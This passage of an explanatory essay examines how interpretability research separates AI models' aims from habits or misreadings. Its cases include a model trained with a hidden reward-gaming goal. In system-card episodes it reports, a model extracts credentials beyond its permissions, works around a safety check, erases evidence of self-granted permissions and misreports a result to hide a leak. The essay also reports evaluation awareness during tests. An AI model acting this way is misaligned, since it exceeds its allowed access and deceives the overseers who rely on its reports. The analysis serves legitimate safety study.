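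Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, calls the cosine case "motivated reasoning" and the imaginary calculator "bullshitting", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. People who reason toward a conclusion they like often convince themselves of it. So neither label implies that Claude lied, though "motivated" does imply a motive that nobody has found.

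If a user asks Claude to check their answer and gets the same answer back, with working steered by their suggestion, they are misled whether or not Claude intended any harm. The working gives them more confidence in the answer than they should have. For that user, the steering matters more than Claude's intent.

The effect also appears in multiple-choice questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models such questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from the activations before a model had written any reasoning. Such a probe can't show that the model is trying to hide anything, but it could still warn a user not to rely on the explanation.

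### The same output from a habit, an aim or a failure to notice

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. It began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, such as a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so it did not disclose them when asked.

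When a model pursues one aim by means that nobody trained it to use, that is good evidence that the aim is real, and the internal evidence supports this. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same text without conversation formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

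But a feature that is active in every conversation isn't evidence that the aim produced any particular answer. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model replied "Chocolate". In the graph for this answer, the features for the flaws contributed only weakly, and features that respond to recipes in general contributed most. Training therefore seems to have left the model with a habit of recommending chocolate as well as an aim of pleasing the reward model. Suppressing the features for the flaws still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the habit was not enough without the aim, and the answer can't simply be attributed to one or the other.

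In another case, the internals suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan what it did. A user asked it to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make the result. Claude wrote the word, began to explain and then refused in its next sentence. The graph suggests that it assembled the word letter by letter without representing what the letters would spell. Even after writing the word, it didn't connect it with a request for instructions. So it seems not to have agreed to help make a bomb and then changed its mind, as someone reading the conversation might think. When the researchers strengthened a feature for bomb-making at that point, Claude could refuse immediately.

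The evidence that Claude had no plan here is convincing because the researchers found what produced the word instead, and because supplying the missing representation changed what Claude did.

### When an audit finds nothing

Researchers usually have much less evidence. Hanna and Ameisen point out that planning inside the network could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking reassurance when their method finds no such planning, because they think the method would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety. They say that finding nothing would provide only "a very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous.

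The researchers also had advantages that an auditor wouldn't have. They had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem, and they already knew that one model had a hidden goal. Their prompts were short. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words, while an agent that deletes a folder may have written thousands of words first.

Finding a plan can also mislead an auditor. A network can contain a plan and act against it, as Leela did in the forgotten chess puzzles, so a representation of a harmful outcome doesn't show that the model would have brought it about.

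### Lost, or heading somewhere else?

A system can also fail at its task because it has the facts wrong. Arghal and colleagues looked for such failures in their grid agent, which runs on the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

The model received a grid as text, with its own position, the goal and the walls marked, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes. For each combination of size and density, the model ran ten times on each of ten grids. It chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

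The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. As with the photographs, someone who saw only the detour could reasonably conclude that the agent was after the key, although the prompt had asked it to reach the goal and it nearly always did so on the grids without the door.

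Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from activations just before the model started reasoning, to find out what the agent took its surroundings to be. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was worse at walls. They then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves matched one of these. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of direction toward the goal.

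That is a sensible way to separate mistakes from aims, but the figure probably overstates how many wrong moves come from the agent misreading the grid. There are only four moves and often more than one good one, so some wrong moves will suit a slightly different grid by chance. Errors in the probe can also raise the figure. If the probe leaves out a wall, a walk into a dead end will look sensible on the reconstructed grid, even if the agent had not overlooked the wall.

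The researchers also decoded the agent's next moves from the model's activations. Their decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. It predicted the first five moves together better from the activations before the reasoning, but got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid toward the next move.

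All of this evidence comes from probes, and the interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. So the agent may use the map that the probe found, or the map may be a by-product of some other computation. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

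### How Anthropic has described its models' aims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company shared only with selected partners, uses the same kinds of evidence to analyse episodes in which early versions of the model broke rules or took reckless steps. The researchers examined the model's features, steered it and, as in the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, used a tool that describes activations in English but can invent details.

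In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. During this, features for security risks were active, and the English descriptions included the word "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model had some awareness of crossing a boundary, but that neither method gives clear evidence that it knew its actions were wrong. More tentatively, the researchers "speculate" that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

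Steering experiments showed why the researchers were right to be careful. When they weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code, which had been active during the search, the model stopped searching for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened the feature, the searching also declined, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, strengthening such a feature a little increased the bad behaviour, and strengthening it further led to refusals. An auditor who sees only that the feature is active during a bad action therefore can't know whether it is helping to produce the action or registering that the action is bad.

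In another case Anthropic describes, an automatic safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then left a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and rule-breaking were active, but the English descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features track the evasion of a check, but not a belief that evading it was wrong.

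Anthropic used stronger words about a case from training, in which a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. A feature that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, and Anthropic writes that the model internally represented the restriction it was ignoring as morally wrong. That claim relies heavily on the feature's label, particularly for an action that did no harm.

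The strongest wording concerns two cover-ups. In one, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. It explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the English description of the clean-up was that it would avoid detection. In the other, the model was told not to read certain records, but an overly broad search turned up the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight", as it put it in its written reasoning.

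The second cover-up is the best evidence of an aim to mislead in any of these cases. The model changed its answer because of how it would look, so its target included what a reader would believe, unlike in the cosine problem. Most of that evidence is in the written reasoning. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at the same time, which supports it, but they would be much harder to interpret without the sentence about the margin. As with the cosine problem, an intervention could test this. If suppressing those features led the model to report the narrow margin or admit the leak, they would have helped produce the concealment.

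Anthropic's researchers found no worrying features active when the model wrote the broad search, and they take this to suggest that the leak was "genuinely accidental". They are probably right, since the model was working on an unrelated problem at the time. But the inactive features add little evidence, because features that the researchers hadn't identified could have been active.

In these episodes, Anthropic mostly describes what a model represented while it acted, and its overall judgements are about risk. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment chapter, reports that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but that risks remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with an earlier model. "Found no" and "no new" are appropriate for methods that miss a lot, but readers can easily mistake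 them for claims that the model has no misaligned goals.

Good behaviour raises the same difficulty. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) argues that researchers can't trust tests to reveal a model's real dispositions unless they can detect deception, and that methods which read the internals are the more promising way to detect it. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it suspected a test. In Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns contained signs that it took the situation for an evaluation, and in most of those cases it didn't say so. The researchers found such signs in seven of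 about 2,700 turns of ordinary use inside the company.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still refuse for the reasons it gives, just as a driver who notices a police car may already have been keeping to the speed limit. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and checking whether it still refuses.
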